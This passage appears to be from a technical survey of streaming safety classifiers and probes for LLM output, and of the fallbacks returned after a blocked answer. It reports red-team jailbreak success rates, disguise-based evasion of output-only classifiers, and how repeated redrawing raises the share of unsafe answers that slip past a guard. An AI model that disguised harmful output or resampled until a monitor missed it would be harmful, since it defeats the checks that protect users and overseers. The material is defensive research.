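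The output classifier is a language model with a value head, a single linear layer that turns the model's internal state after each token into one number, the logit $z_t$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the logit into a probability $p_t$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t),$$

where $y$ is the label of the whole answer and BCE is the cross-entropy described above. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier from forgetting how language works. The sum has a term for every token, so every position contributes to the learning.

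In use, however, the filter stops at the first score above the threshold, and lower scores later on can't bring the answer back. Sharma and colleagues therefore also used the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far:

$$p_t = \max_{s \le t}\ \sigma(z_s).$$

A harmless answer of four tokens might have scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Scored token by token, its loss is $0.11 + 1.20 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.64$. Under the cumulative maximum, the scores become 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the loss more than doubles to 3.72. The increase reflects that the false alarm would have cut off the rest of the user's answer. A harmful answer needs only one confident alarm, because the score then stays high.

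Training on the cumulative maximum corrects only the highest-scoring token, which can make the process unstable. Sharma and colleagues started with the token-by-token scores and shifted gradually to the cumulative maximum, completing the change three quarters of the way through training.

### Two systems behind the 2025 results

The paper's best-known results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. None of the 113 jailbreak reports showed it answering all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine showed it answering more than six. Some of those high scores came from very long answers that earned points from the automatic grader but weren't especially useful.

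Anthropic then trained new classifiers on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with many more kinds of harmless content in the constitution and a ban that covered only chemical weapons. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the computation needed to answer by 23.7%. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% without classifiers. But the red-teamers had not targeted this system. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the wider constitution that the red-teamers had faced, the resulting classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

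In a rerun of a tenth of the red-team prompts, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

### Reading the answer together with the request

The 2025 output classifier read the answer without the request, so an attacker could try to get the model to answer in terms that sound innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Anthropic, replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier that reads the request together with the answer so far. It checks the request first, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes.

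Disguise also hurts the attacker by making the model's answers less accurate. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when it could write normally, but only 49% and 32.3% under two kinds of disguise. That gap worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the pair it replaced, because it used a larger model to check the output. Anthropic then looked inside the chat model for a way to judge output with less computing.

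### A probe that learns from whole-answer labels

While a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers for each token, called activations. A linear probe reads these and takes a weighted sum,

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b,$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$ and training sets $W$ and $b$. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

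A single odd word can produce a very high logit, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits over 16 tokens in training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose harmless text gets logits of −4 and one odd word gets +8. That word alone would get a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average over 16 tokens is −3.25, or about 4%. Averaging also delays the detection of harmful text. If harmful tokens get logits of +4, the average doesn't reach zero, or a 50% probability, until the eighth one. In deployment, the probe uses an exponential moving average, which behaves similarly but stores only one number.

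This still leaves the problem of the harmless opening. The solution was to weight each position by how harmful the probe thinks it is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\text{BCE}(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues used $\tau = 1$. With that value, if an answer has three positions with averaged logits of −4, −4 and +4, their weights are about 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.9993.

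| True label of the answer | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.35 | 4.02 |

If the answer is harmful, equal weights penalize the probe for scoring the first two positions as harmless, although they may well be. The softmax weights give those positions almost no weight. If the answer is harmless, the false alarm at the end dominates the softmax-weighted loss. The probe can't avoid a penalty by scoring every position low, either. If it scores a harmful answer −4 throughout, all the weights are equal and the loss is 4.02. Softmax weighting acts like a smoother version of the cumulative maximum from 2025.

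Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teaming. Attacks succeeded least often when training used both the averaging and the weighting, and most often when it used neither. When the probe used activations from every layer, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. This rate was nearly as low as that of a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two separate classifiers, which made mistakes more similar to each other's than the probe and classifier did.

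### What the cascade costs

Anthropic uses the probe as the first judge in a cascade. If the first judge costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $e$ of exchanges, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

An earlier version used two separate classifiers, the first using about a third as much compute as the second. The first escalated roughly 10% of traffic to the second, so with $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 3$ the total compute was $1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.3$, and the first classifier accounted for 77% of it. Replacing the first classifier with a probe makes $c_1$ almost zero. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which gives $0.055 \times 3 = 0.165$, about an eighth of the earlier total. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

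For an escalated exchange, the filter combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, the combined score is −0.25, or a 44% probability of harm. The classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result, but only if its score is far enough from zero.

The follow-up paper compares four systems. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

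| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

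The final system's refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which began on December 1, 2025 and recorded what the system would have refused. Out of a million exchanges, the system would escalate about 55,000 and refuse about 500. The paper does not report how many of those refusals were correct.

This 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% refused by the last-generation system in the same follow-up paper. The cascade without a probe refused even less. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, which is seven or eight times higher, but the 2025 figure is an increase over an unguarded model, measured on 5,000 conversations with a different constitution and thresholds. The large gain is in computation. If the last generation added about a quarter to the computation needed to answer, as the 2025 system did, the final one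 would add less than 1%.

The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. Finding the vulnerability took 30 of about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. No attack on the final system answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the bounty programme does not represent the most capable attackers. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two separate classifiers, using automated tools and much effort.

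### Labelling the point where harm begins

Other developers have tried to give the guard better labels. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained the Streaming Content Monitor on FineHarm, a set of 29,000 requests and answers with a label for every token. They first tried asking a strong language model to mark the harmful words, and comparing the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored one. Neither method produced sensible labels, so they had a language model label each sentence and counted every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. In "they deserve a beating", the harmful words would be "deserve" and "beating". The rule is crude, since a harmless noun in a harmful sentence gets the same label as a dangerous one.

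The monitor also learns from the whole answer. During training, an extra scorer gives the finished answer a harm score $c$, and a penalty keeps this consistent with the highest token score $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\ln(1 - c + cm).$$

If the answer scores 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. Raising that token score to 0.9 reduces the penalty to 0.09. In use, the monitor drops the extra scorer and stops the answer after $k$ flagged tokens, where the operator chooses $k$.

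On FineHarm the monitor reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers) above 0.95 after processing 18% of the tokens on average. However, the data set makes early detection easier, because all but 160 of its 12,837 harmful answers were responses to harmful requests. Labeling each answer solely by whether the request was harmful would give a macro F1 of about 0.78 on the full set.

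Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Alibaba's guard, learns where an answer first becomes unsafe. Its labels come from sampling and judging continuations, and they are tied to one tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. StreamGuard does not need an exact boundary. For a given prefix, four language models write four endings each, and a guard that reads whole answers scores all sixteen. If four score 1 and the rest score 0, the prefix gets a label of 0.25. The label is attached to text, so developers can reuse it for a guard with a different tokenizer.

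*Predict, Don't React* compares the 8-billion-parameter versions of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 harmful answers, each with a harmful sentence marked. StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of the answers by the end of that sentence and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 89.9% and missed 7.9%. But the marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the answers, so the test includes few answers that turn harmful late.

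When the researchers used the highest of the sixteen scores instead of the average, the share stopped in time rose to 95.1%. The false-positive rate on harmless answers that resemble harmful ones also rose, from 4.5% to 6.8%.

### Other guards that read activations

In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier streaming guards for learning from answers written by models other than the ones they protect. Their benchmark, StreamGuardBench, contains 268,000 pairs of requests and answers. The answers come from ten open models, so a guard can be trained and tested on the output of the model it protects. Their guard, also called Kelp, is an add-on with 20 million parameters. It reads the chat model's activations and keeps a small memory that it updates at every token. Kelp added about 0.42 milliseconds per token.

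Kelp needs only whole-answer labels, because its loss assumes that an answer starts harmless and turns harmful at most once. Training pushes the scores of the first ten tokens towards "harmless" and those of the last ten towards the answer's label. In between, it penalises every change in the score, with an extra penalty for falls. A score that rises once from 0 to 1 has a total change of 1, while one that rises to 1, falls to 0 and rises to 1 again has a total change of 3 and also incurs the extra penalty. The assumption is wrong for an answer that is harmful from its first word, so Kelp may learn to react to such answers a few tokens late.

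An ablation, which removed one part of Kelp at a time, shows why streaming needs its own loss. On prompts from the WildGuard data set, Kelp's memory with an ordinary loss reached an F1 of 0.84 when only the final token's score counted. This fell to 0.51 when any token could stop the answer, as in real use. With Kelp's own loss, it was 0.83. For a simple probe without the memory, Kelp's loss lowered the F1 from 0.50 to 0.41.

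*PGuard* uses labels for stretches of text, which are easier to judge than single tokens. The loss applies only to a few positions near the end of each stretch, where most of the evidence is already available. A version with memory reached an average F1 of 0.860 on answers, compared with 0.795 for one that scored each position separately. Verdicts were also steadier in versions with one kind of memory. In about 93% of the answers these versions flagged, the score stayed above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row, compared with 60–69% for versions without memory. But on requests about cyberattacks and weapons, the version without memory did best on the same chat model.

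Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, do without token labels and without training a classifier. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers run harmful and harmless texts through an existing guard and record each feature's peak value in each text. They then score feature $j$ by how well it separates the two groups:

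$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_{\text{safe}}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the peaks. The 32 best features become the guard. At each token it adds up their values, weighted by $s_j$, and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold.

In 300 answers, people marked the first harmful token. NExT-Guard tended to stop close to that point, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor often stopped earlier. Fang and colleagues call these early stops premature, but they could also be correct predictions, since all 300 answers did turn harmful. Telling the two apart would require counting how often the same guards stop harmless answers.

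### Asking for a second opinion

*FreoStream*, which predicts how an answer will continue before confirming a block, provides the most direct evidence on this point. Its second judge was trained on data made from answers cut off at random points. For each one, GPT-4o summarized the likely continuation and reasoned about its safety, and another model removed summaries that did not fit the real ending.

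FreoStream's large drop in wrongful blocking came from this second judge. With GPT-4o as the chat model, removing the judge brought the average rate of wrongful blocking back up to 28.7% but hardly changed the share of successful attacks (12.0% without the judge, 12.5% with it). With DeepSeek-R1, the judge cut wrongful blocking from 20.9% to 9.4%.

FreoStream also tries to improve the first judge by using the reasoning data. During training, a gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the model. FreoStream takes the gradient $g_r$ from the reasoning data and keeps only the part that points along $g_s$, the gradient from token-labelled safety data. The update is then

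$$g = g_s + \lambda c\,g_s = (1 + \lambda c)\,g_s, \qquad c = \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}.$$

(The paper also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) Under this formula, the reasoning data can change the size of a step but not the line along which the model moves. Successful attacks fell from 17.1% to 12.5% with this training, but that may be due mostly to the extra token-labelled data, whose labels came from a larger Qwen guard. The ablation can't show whether this is so, because it doesn't include plain training on the same labels.

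PGuard can also pass flagged answers to a separate guard that reasons about them. The first guard flagged 0.215% of answers to everyday instructions, and the second guard's review reduced this to 0.056%, or 16 answers. The second guard cannot catch anything that the first one missed. Anthropic's cascade has the same limit, because an attack that the probe doesn't flag never reaches the second judge.

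### Which gains hold across test sets

Fang and colleagues and the PGuard team both tested three of these guards on data sets with the same names. The table shows the guards' F1 scores on answers, in percent.

| Guard | BeaverTails, NExT-Guard paper | BeaverTails, PGuard paper | Aegis 2.0, NExT-Guard paper | Aegis 2.0, PGuard paper | SafeRLHF, NExT-Guard paper | SafeRLHF, PGuard paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
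| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 83.4 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 77.7 | 59.8 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 84.2 | 85.1 | 81.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 93.0 |
| NExT-Guard | 81.2 | 76.6 | 82.9 | 77.9 | 88.8 | 80.0 |

The SafeRLHF scores of the first two guards differ by about 30 points between the papers, so the two groups must have used different samples or labels. This matters because NExT-Guard's lead comes from that data set. It averaged 84.3% over the three sets, compared with 77.0% for the best rival, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, but it was behind that rival on BeaverTails and nearly level with it on Aegis 2.0. Over the eight sets in the PGuard paper, NExT-Guard averaged only 63.4%, while the larger Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged 83.0%. NExT-Guard also flagged 44% of the harmless answers in two sets designed to provoke false alarms. The retest differed from Fang and colleagues' main test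 in using activations from an ordinary chat model instead of a guard.

The Streaming Content Monitor has a similar problem. In the PGuard paper, it scored 97.3% on FineHarm but averaged 78.2% over the eight sets, including FineHarm. Kelp averaged 73.2% in Fang and colleagues' comparison, slightly below the monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream. Kelp's makers could fairly object that the comparison used other models' answers, the kind of test they had set out to replace.

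A single guard's score depends on how strictly the operator applies the rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists an F1 of 70.5% on SafeRLHF for the 8-billion-parameter guard that judges whole answers if "controversial" counts as unsafe, and 64.2% if it counts as safe. On the XSTest set, counting "controversial" as safe gave the higher score. A difference of a few points between two guards may therefore reflect the test set's policy more than the training method.

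Some findings are more robust. In three separate comparisons, Qwen3Guard's whole-answer version scored 2.0 to 3.6 points higher on average than its streaming version of the same size. Anthropic and the Kelp and PGuard papers all found that combining evidence from several tokens improved the detection of harmful answers. They used different chat models and data, so this result is unlikely to be specific to one benchmark.

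False alarms on ordinary conversations remain a weak point for general-purpose guards. On answers from WildChat, a collection of real user chats that the PGuard paper treats as harmless, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 1.9%, PGuard between 4.4% and 5.4%, and the Streaming Content Monitor 9.1%. Anthropic set the thresholds of its separate classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Those classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the other guards also cover hate, sexual content, violence and other topics that come up far more often in chats.

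## Choosing what to return in place of a blocked answer

After the judge rejects a draft, the filter has to send something else. The water tank's shield always has a replacement that its designer computed in advance and proved safe. A chatbot has many possible replacements, usually with no proof that any of them is safe, and a badly chosen one can do harm even when the judge was right to reject the draft.

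### Eight replacements for one draft

Suppose a customer asks a parcel company's chatbot why a delivery is late and when it will come. The bot can read the depot's notes and drafts this reply: "Your parcel is late because our driver, Dana Whitlock, is in hospital. You can reach her on 555-0142. It should arrive on Thursday." The company forbids the bot to share personal information about staff, so the guard blocks the draft.

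| Fallback | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Redact the span | "Your parcel is late because our driver, [NAME], is in hospital. You can reach her on [PHONE]. It should arrive on Thursday." |
| Rewrite the draft | "Your parcel is late because of a staff absence. It should arrive on Thursday." |
| Ask the model again, with the reason | "Sorry about the delay. Your parcel should arrive on Thursday, and our support line can tell you more." |
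| Draw another draft | Perhaps just the delivery day, perhaps the driver's name again |
| Return a fixed refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." |
| Give a partial answer or referral | "I can't discuss our staff, but the tracking page shows your delivery date." |
| Hand over to a person | "A colleague will reply here within the hour." |
| End with an error | No text, only a record that the output check blocked the answer |

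Redaction and rewriting keep part of the draft. When the model is prompted again, it receives the draft but generates a new answer. The remaining options discard the draft.

Keeping more of the draft isn't always better. The redacted version still reveals that the driver is in hospital, because a program that looks for names and phone numbers doesn't detect health information. The fixed refusal reveals nothing about her, but it also withholds the delivery day, which broke no rule. The rewrite is clearly the best result here, if the filter can produce it reliably.

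(A filter can also pass the request to a fallback model, and an agent that is partway through a task may need a recovery policy.)

### Testing a fallback before relying on it

A fallback has to be safe in the situation where the user receives it. A stock refusal is harmless to the parcel customer, but it may be a poor reply to someone who has just written about suicide. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, cites research on mental health support in which refusal unfolded as a "relational experience" rather than a single safety event. Deleting text can be dangerous too. A filter that removes sentences it can't trace to a source could cut "Do not take this with alcohol" from a medical answer, making it worse than the draft.

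For the most serious topics, the fallback may include more than a message. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced interventions in ChatGPT that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), when someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT shows a warning that explains the consequences. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available during the pause.

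The fallback must also be available whenever an answer is blocked. A rewrite needs a working model, and a handover needs someone on duty. Handing over all 1,095 blocked answers in the earlier threshold example would take staff 91 hours at five minutes each. A fixed message stored in the application needs neither a model nor a person, so any sequence of fallbacks should end with such a message or with an error that the application can handle.

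Some substitutes take too long to produce. In the 800-token example, the draft and its check took 8.05 seconds. A second draft of the same length brings the wait to about 16 seconds, while a stored message adds almost no time.

If a model wrote the fallback, the guard has to check it too. A rewrite may keep the forbidden detail in other words, such as "our driver in the hospital on Elm Street." The check on the rewrite can also fail, which is another reason to end with a text that people have reviewed in advance.

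A substitute response should tell the user that the answer was blocked and what to do next. A customer asking about a parcel, for example, should be told that asking again won't help but the tracking page will. The response should also include a field that the calling software can check, because software can't reliably detect a refusal from its wording. Anthropic warns that in batch jobs, a refused request is marked "succeeded", so a developer who counts only errored results would miss it.

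### Failure actions in rails software

Guardrails AI, an open-source library of checks for model output, lets the developer choose what happens when output fails each check. Its *Error and Remediation* describes seven possible actions, and its *OnFail Actions* shows what they do when the output "damn you!" fails a check for toxic language.

| Action | Result for "damn you!" | Works with streaming? |
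|---|---|---|
| `noop` | The user gets it unchanged, and the library logs the failure | Yes |
| `exception` | The calling program gets an error | Yes |
| `reask` | The model gets an error message and tries again | No |
| `fix` | "you!" | No |
| `filter` | An empty response (in structured data, only the failing field disappears) | No |
| `refrain` | An empty response | No |
| `fix_reask` | "you!" if it passes a second check; otherwise the model tries again | No |

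The default action is `noop`, so if a developer installs a check without choosing an action, the check logs violations but doesn't filter them. With streaming, the only choices are to log the failure or raise an error, since the user may already have the text that the other actions would change.

Guardrails AI's documentation mentions a second check only for `fix_reask`, so `fix_reask` is safer than plain `fix` when a repair might be incomplete. For example, the sample text in *Use on_fail actions* contains a name and an email address. The built-in fix masks both, but in another example the list of detected spans contains only the name. A custom action that deleted the listed spans would leave the email address in place.

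In another example on that page, a re-ask produces an answer that passes the check but is useless to the user. The request is for a fake person and email address. The check for personal data rejects the first answer, and after one retry the model returns a "fictional person" called `<PERSON>`, whose address is `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`. The check was arguably wrong to reject the first answer, since the person didn't exist.

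Guardrails AI recommends re-asking the model or fixing the output for simple uses. For more complex uses, it recommends raising an exception, which lets the application handle each kind of failure differently.

NeMo Guardrails returns a predefined message by default. When its self-check on the output fails, the toolkit runs a step called `bot refuse to respond` and stops. The developer can replace the standard apology by redefining that step. NVIDIA's *Exceptions and Error Handling* describes an alternative for software that calls the toolkit. If the developer sets `enable_rails_exceptions` to true, the toolkit returns a structured record with the type of exception, an identifier, a time and a message. Each rail has its own exception type, so a program can respond differently to a failed fact check and a failed safety check.

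The sample code on that page responds to an exception with the message "I'm sorry, but I cannot process that request at the moment." Copying this message for a policy block is questionable because "at the moment" suggests a temporary fault and encourages the user to try again.

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24 describe three explicit outcomes that a rail can return: allow, block and transform. Transform covers masking and other edits. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* similarly lists "block", which substitutes a set message, and "mask", which replaces sensitive text with identifier tags.

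A filter also needs a fallback for when the check itself breaks. In version 0.24, one of NeMo's two engines began to distinguish a policy block from a rail that failed to run, and its streaming output rails now block the text if a check fails to run ("fail closed"). This protects users from unchecked text but can produce puzzling refusals. If a reasoning model used as the self-check judge reaches its token limit before giving a verdict, the toolkit treats the empty verdict as unsafe. NVIDIA sets that limit at 1,024 tokens by default and advises raising it for reasoning models. Operators who don't raise it may see a jump in blocked answers unrelated to the answers' content.

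### What happens when the filter redraws until something passes

Drawing another draft seems harmless, since the guard checks every draft. But each new draft also gives the guard another chance to miss something.

Suppose that 90% of a model's drafts for a certain request are unsafe. The guard misses 5% of unsafe drafts and wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones. On a single draft, there are three possible results:

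- The draft is unsafe and passes, with probability $0.9 \times 0.05 = 4.5\%$.
- The draft is safe and passes, with probability $0.1 \times 0.99 = 9.9\%$.
- The guard blocks the draft, with probability 85.6%.

If a block leads to a fixed refusal, the user gets unsafe text 4.5% of the time. If the filter redraws until something passes, it always delivers one of the drafts that pass, and the unsafe share of those is

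$$\frac{4.5}{4.5 + 9.9} = 31.25\%.$$

The guard is as accurate as before, but the filter has replaced nearly all the refusals with further attempts, and 31% of the answers it eventually delivers are unsafe.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact formula for this process. He studies programs that draw many answers to a problem and submit one that a fallible checker accepts, so his formula concerns correct and wrong answers, but the mathematics is the same. Let $u$ be the unsafe share of drafts, $m$ the miss rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and $s = um + (1-u)(1-f)$ the chance that a draft passes. An unsafe draft goes out on attempt $k$ if the guard blocks the first $k-1$ drafts and then misses, which has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}um$. Adding these up over at most $N$ drafts gives

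$$U_N = \frac{um}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

| Drafts allowed | Unsafe answer delivered | Safe answer delivered | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.9% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 18.4% | 73.3% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 25.6% | 62.7% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 54.2% | 21.1% |
| No limit | 31.25% | 68.75% | 0% |

An earlier paper, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), models the same problem with easy and hard tasks and an imperfect checker. Its formula for the chance that the checker rejects a draft also gives 85.6% here.

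With no limit on the number of drafts, the filter needs about seven on average. Each draft takes 8.05 seconds, so the user would wait almost a minute for an answer that has nearly a one-in-three chance of being unsafe.

Checking each draft several times may not help much. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers in one mathematics test were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among such judges reinforces their most common verdict, even when it is wrong. He also analyses a system that draws many candidates and submits the one with the highest score, which for a filter would mean choosing the draft the guard rates safest. With many drafts, the result depends on how often the guard is right about the texts it rates safest, and for a harmful request some of those may be the ones that best disguise the harm.

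A fixed refusal avoids automatically repeating the attempt for an attacker, as redrawing does, but it doesn't entirely solve the problem because the user can send the request again. Even without redrawing, a 4.5% chance of an unsafe answer per request gives someone who sends it ten times a 37% chance of getting at least one. The operator therefore also needs a limit on repeated attempts, such as OpenAI's 24-hour pause.

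### When another draft is worth the risk

Redrawing is safe if the check is exact. When a program tests whether an answer parses as JSON, $m$ and $U_N$ are both zero, however many drafts the filter draws. Likewise, an agent can safely give the water tank's shield a ranked list of proposals because the shield never accepts an action that breaks its rule.

It can also be worthwhile when the guard makes mistakes, because most of the answers blocked in ordinary traffic are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million requests are like the one above, which produces an unsafe draft 90% of the time, and the other 999,900 never produce one. The guard has the same error rates as before.

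| Drafts allowed | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 11.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 31 |

The first retry rescues about 9,900 harmless answers and lets out roughly four more unsafe ones, a ratio of around 2,600 to 1. The second rescues 99 more and lets out another 3.3, a ratio of only 30 to 1. An operator who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block should therefore allow one retry and then refuse. The second retry is less useful because harmful requests make up a growing share of those still blocked, from almost none after the first block to almost all after the third.

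This is too optimistic, because the guard's mistakes on different drafts of an answer to the same request are not independent. If it wrongly blocks an answer about preventing overdoses, the next draft will probably contain the same words. If nine in ten wrong blocks recur, the first retry recovers only about 1,000 answers, or 260 for each extra unsafe one, and the same operator should refuse immediately. Anthropic warns that sending a refused request to the same model again usually leads to another refusal.

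Average rates can also mislead. In one of Iyengar's examples, a model solves 27% of mathematics problems on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. An operator setting a retry limit should likewise test the filter on several drafts for each request rather than rely on an overall rate.

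Telling the model why its draft was blocked can make a safe second draft more likely. Suppose that for the first request, this raises the safe share of drafts from 10% to 80%. With one such retry, the chance of delivering a safe answer is 77.7% and the chance of delivering an unsafe one is 5.4%, compared with 18.4% and 8.4% for a blind retry. The gain disappears if the model only rewords the same harm so that the guard misses it, so the miss rate must also be measured on second drafts.

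### How well rewriting and regeneration work

The most detailed recent test comes from a company that sells this kind of software. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) had four models answer questions about healthcare, finance, law, education, customer support and code. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, such as safety, privacy and transparency. Of 4,276 answers, 426 scored below 7 overall. Each of these went through three treatments, with up to three attempts per treatment.

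| Treatment | Raised above the threshold | Same, on five "fixable" qualities | Usefulness afterwards (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw again without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Return the feedback to the original model | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Have a separate safety-tuned model rewrite the answer | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The separate rewriter repaired nearly everything but made the answers 22.3% less useful than the originals, which scored 4.70 for usefulness. The rewriter was a different model from the ones that wrote the drafts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of using that model. When the original model repaired its own work, usefulness stayed about the same, but feedback helped less than one might expect, since self-repair beat a blind redraw by less than seven points on the fixable qualities. Of the 169 answers that self-repair failed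 to fix, 21 were worse after the repair than before it.

These results apply mainly to mild faults. Only 0.9% of answers failed on safety, while 93% failed on transparency, which includes stating limitations and citing sources. Code made up 175 of the 426 answers. Success meant a better score from the same evaluation system that had supplied the feedback, so some rewrites may have scored better without becoming safer. Verma and colleagues didn't compare the treatments with a fixed refusal, which would have scored very low on usefulness but couldn't have repeated a harmful detail.

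*RISA* (2026) combines refusal and regeneration. It inspects the model's first response and steps in only when other evidence conflicts with it. If the model answered a request that appears harmful, RISA substitutes a refusal. If the model refused a request that appears harmless, RISA prompts it to write a new answer under safety instructions. The paper notes that enforcing a refusal corrects the error directly, whereas fixing an unnecessary refusal depends on what the model writes next. When a request is too unlike the calibration data, RISA keeps the first response. That is sensible for reducing needless refusals, but a filter against severe harms should block uncertain cases instead.

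A system can also redraw only part of an answer. The one described in *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) checks candidate continuations while the model is writing. It rejects any that resemble known bad examples and draws others. If every candidate fails, it goes back to the previous check. In the parcel example, it might keep "Your parcel is late because" and replace only what follows. It lowered the average toxicity score by 29.7% compared with the best earlier method. But it needs control over how the model generates text, and it can replace only text that the user hasn't yet received.

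### Wording the refusal

For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate a total of 3,840 chatbot responses. Each participant played someone with a harmless motive in half of the exchanges and a malicious one in the other half. There were five kinds of response: a bare refusal ("I can't answer that"), a refusal with reasons, an offer of related information, "partial compliance" (general information without usable details), and a complete answer.

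People liked complete answers best, whichever motive they were role-playing, and flat refusals least. Partial compliance did best among the refusals, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explanations and redirections fell in between. Earlier work cited in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* also found that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

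Partial compliance can mislead users in a way that these ratings don't capture. Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague or incomplete answer that doesn't say the model is refusing, so a user may take it for the best answer available. For the parcel customer, "I can't discuss our staff, but the tracking page shows your delivery date" keeps most of the benefit without hiding the refusal. The researchers also found that models seldom produce partial compliance, and that the reward models used to train them often rank it last. An operator who wants it as a fallback will probably have to write it into the application.

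The study used single exchanges with prepared responses, and all the participants were in the United States. Nobody could verify that they stayed in their assigned roles.

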